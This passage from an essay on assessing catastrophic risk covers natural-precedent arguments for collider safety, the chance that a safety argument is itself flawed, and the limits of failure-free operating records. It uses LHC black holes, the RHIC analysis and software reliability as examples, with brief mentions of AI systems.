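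Cosmic rays strike the Earth with collision energies above 100 TeV, several times the LHC's maximum of 14 TeV. They have therefore already produced anything the collider can make, many times, and the Earth still exists. This argument is not specific to black holes, so it appears to cover any dangerous product, including ones no physicist has imagined.

The comparison depends on the speed of the collision's products as well as the collision's energy. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever they produce flies onwards at nearly the speed of light. The collider's beams meet head-on and can produce something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. This difference in speed does not matter if the product has an electric charge, because ordinary matter slows charged particles down. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses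 of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop heavier ones. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through both, so their survival is no evidence that a slow one held by the Earth's gravity would be harmless.

Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity departs from its familiar form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not grow significantly inside the Earth within the solar system's lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Wherever the growth rate was uncertain, they assumed the worst case,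 which is the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

This argument about black holes is very good, but it relies on a model of how they move and grow. Because physicists had a particular danger in mind, they noticed that speed and charge have to match. For a danger that nobody has described, they would not know which differences matter. Engineers who borrow B's records from towns with plastic pipes have the same problem.

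The precedent must also be one that people could have seen fail. As Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, everyone who looks for evidence lives on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival alone does not show that such disasters are rare. The white dwarfs avoid most of this problem, because astronomers could survive the collapse of a distant star and notice that it was gone.

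The comparison with nature has to be redone for each new machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider and considered further ways in which stars could acquire black holes. Cosmic rays have tested high-energy collisions, but many inventions, such as a new financial market run by AI systems, have no natural counterpart.

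### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

An argument for safety can also contain a mistake. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability is

$$P(X) = P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A) + P(A)\,P(X \mid A).$$

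In their example, a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} + 0.999 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.000001,$$

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Improving the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would change almost nothing.

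A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers would never be retracted. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, put the yearly risk below two in a billion in about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. It did contain a flaw, the one Tegmark and Bostrom found, and by then the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a reassuring conclusion. (Ord and colleagues also cite Castle Bravo as a failed model, but they use the disputed lithium story.)

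The formula follows from the rules of probability, so critics can only dispute the numbers that go into it. The hardest to estimate is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, because it applies when the best available reasoning has failed. In Ord and colleagues' LHC example, if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider's operation, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, $P(X \mid \neg A)$ would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without a further argument.

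One objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument for its safety is infallible either. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but is less helpful for a powerful new technology, where people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

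For disinfectant B, the formula is the same as the earlier one for causes that nobody has thought of, with $P(\neg A)$ in place of $c$. The formula also shows how a second argument can help. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano used this kind of backup. They argued first that black holes evaporate, then that stable ones would probably keep their charge and so would stop in the Earth or the Sun, and finally that dense stars rule out the dangerous neutral ones. Two formal proofs from the same world model don't offer this protection against omitted channels, because if the model leaves out lead, both proofs are wrong about the world for the same reason.

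### What failure-free running can show

Engineers often trust a system because it has worked for years. Its operating record includes the effects of every omitted channel that was active during that time, so this evidence does not depend on a world model that includes those channels. But it cannot support claims of extreme safety.

Littlewood and Strigini examined this limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours had prompted the paper.

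A system that fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour has a probability of $e^{-\lambda t}$ of running for $t$ hours without a failure. This probability falls to 5 percent at about $3/\lambda$ hours, so testers need a failure-free run of that length to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $\lambda$. To show that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, they need about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

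A Bayesian calculation gives an equally modest result. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at first, then after $t$ hours without failure, the chance of $s$ more such hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

Ten years without failure therefore give an even chance of ten more. After 100,000 hours without failure, which is more than 11 years, the chance of another billion failure-free hours is one in 10,000. Someone who already had strong reasons to expect a tiny failure rate can be more confident than this, but that confidence comes mainly from those reasons, which may be flawed.

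Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including models of how reliability improves as engineers fix faults, calculations from a system's structure, and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining all of this evidence raises the reliability one can justify, but not nearly enough. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high reliability before software goes into use. Regulators have had to approve systems anyway. *Design for validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who admitted that there were limits to what the authority could verify about the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified.

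These calculations assume that the future resembles the test. A new action has $t = 0$, so the formula gives no confidence in even one safe hour. Engineers could apply the record of earlier changes of treatment to B, but they would again have to judge which changes are comparable. An AI system's past plans raise the same difficulty, especially if developers have since replaced the system with a more capable one that makes different plans.

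The plant could have built a record for B gradually, for instance by using it in one street and testing the residents' blood. That would probably have revealed the lead. But a small trial can miss a harm that takes longer than the trial to appear, or one that appears only at scale. The Millennium Bridge, for example, swayed badly only when the number of people on it passed a critical level. Some actions also cannot be tried on a small scale, such as releasing an organism that spreads by itself.
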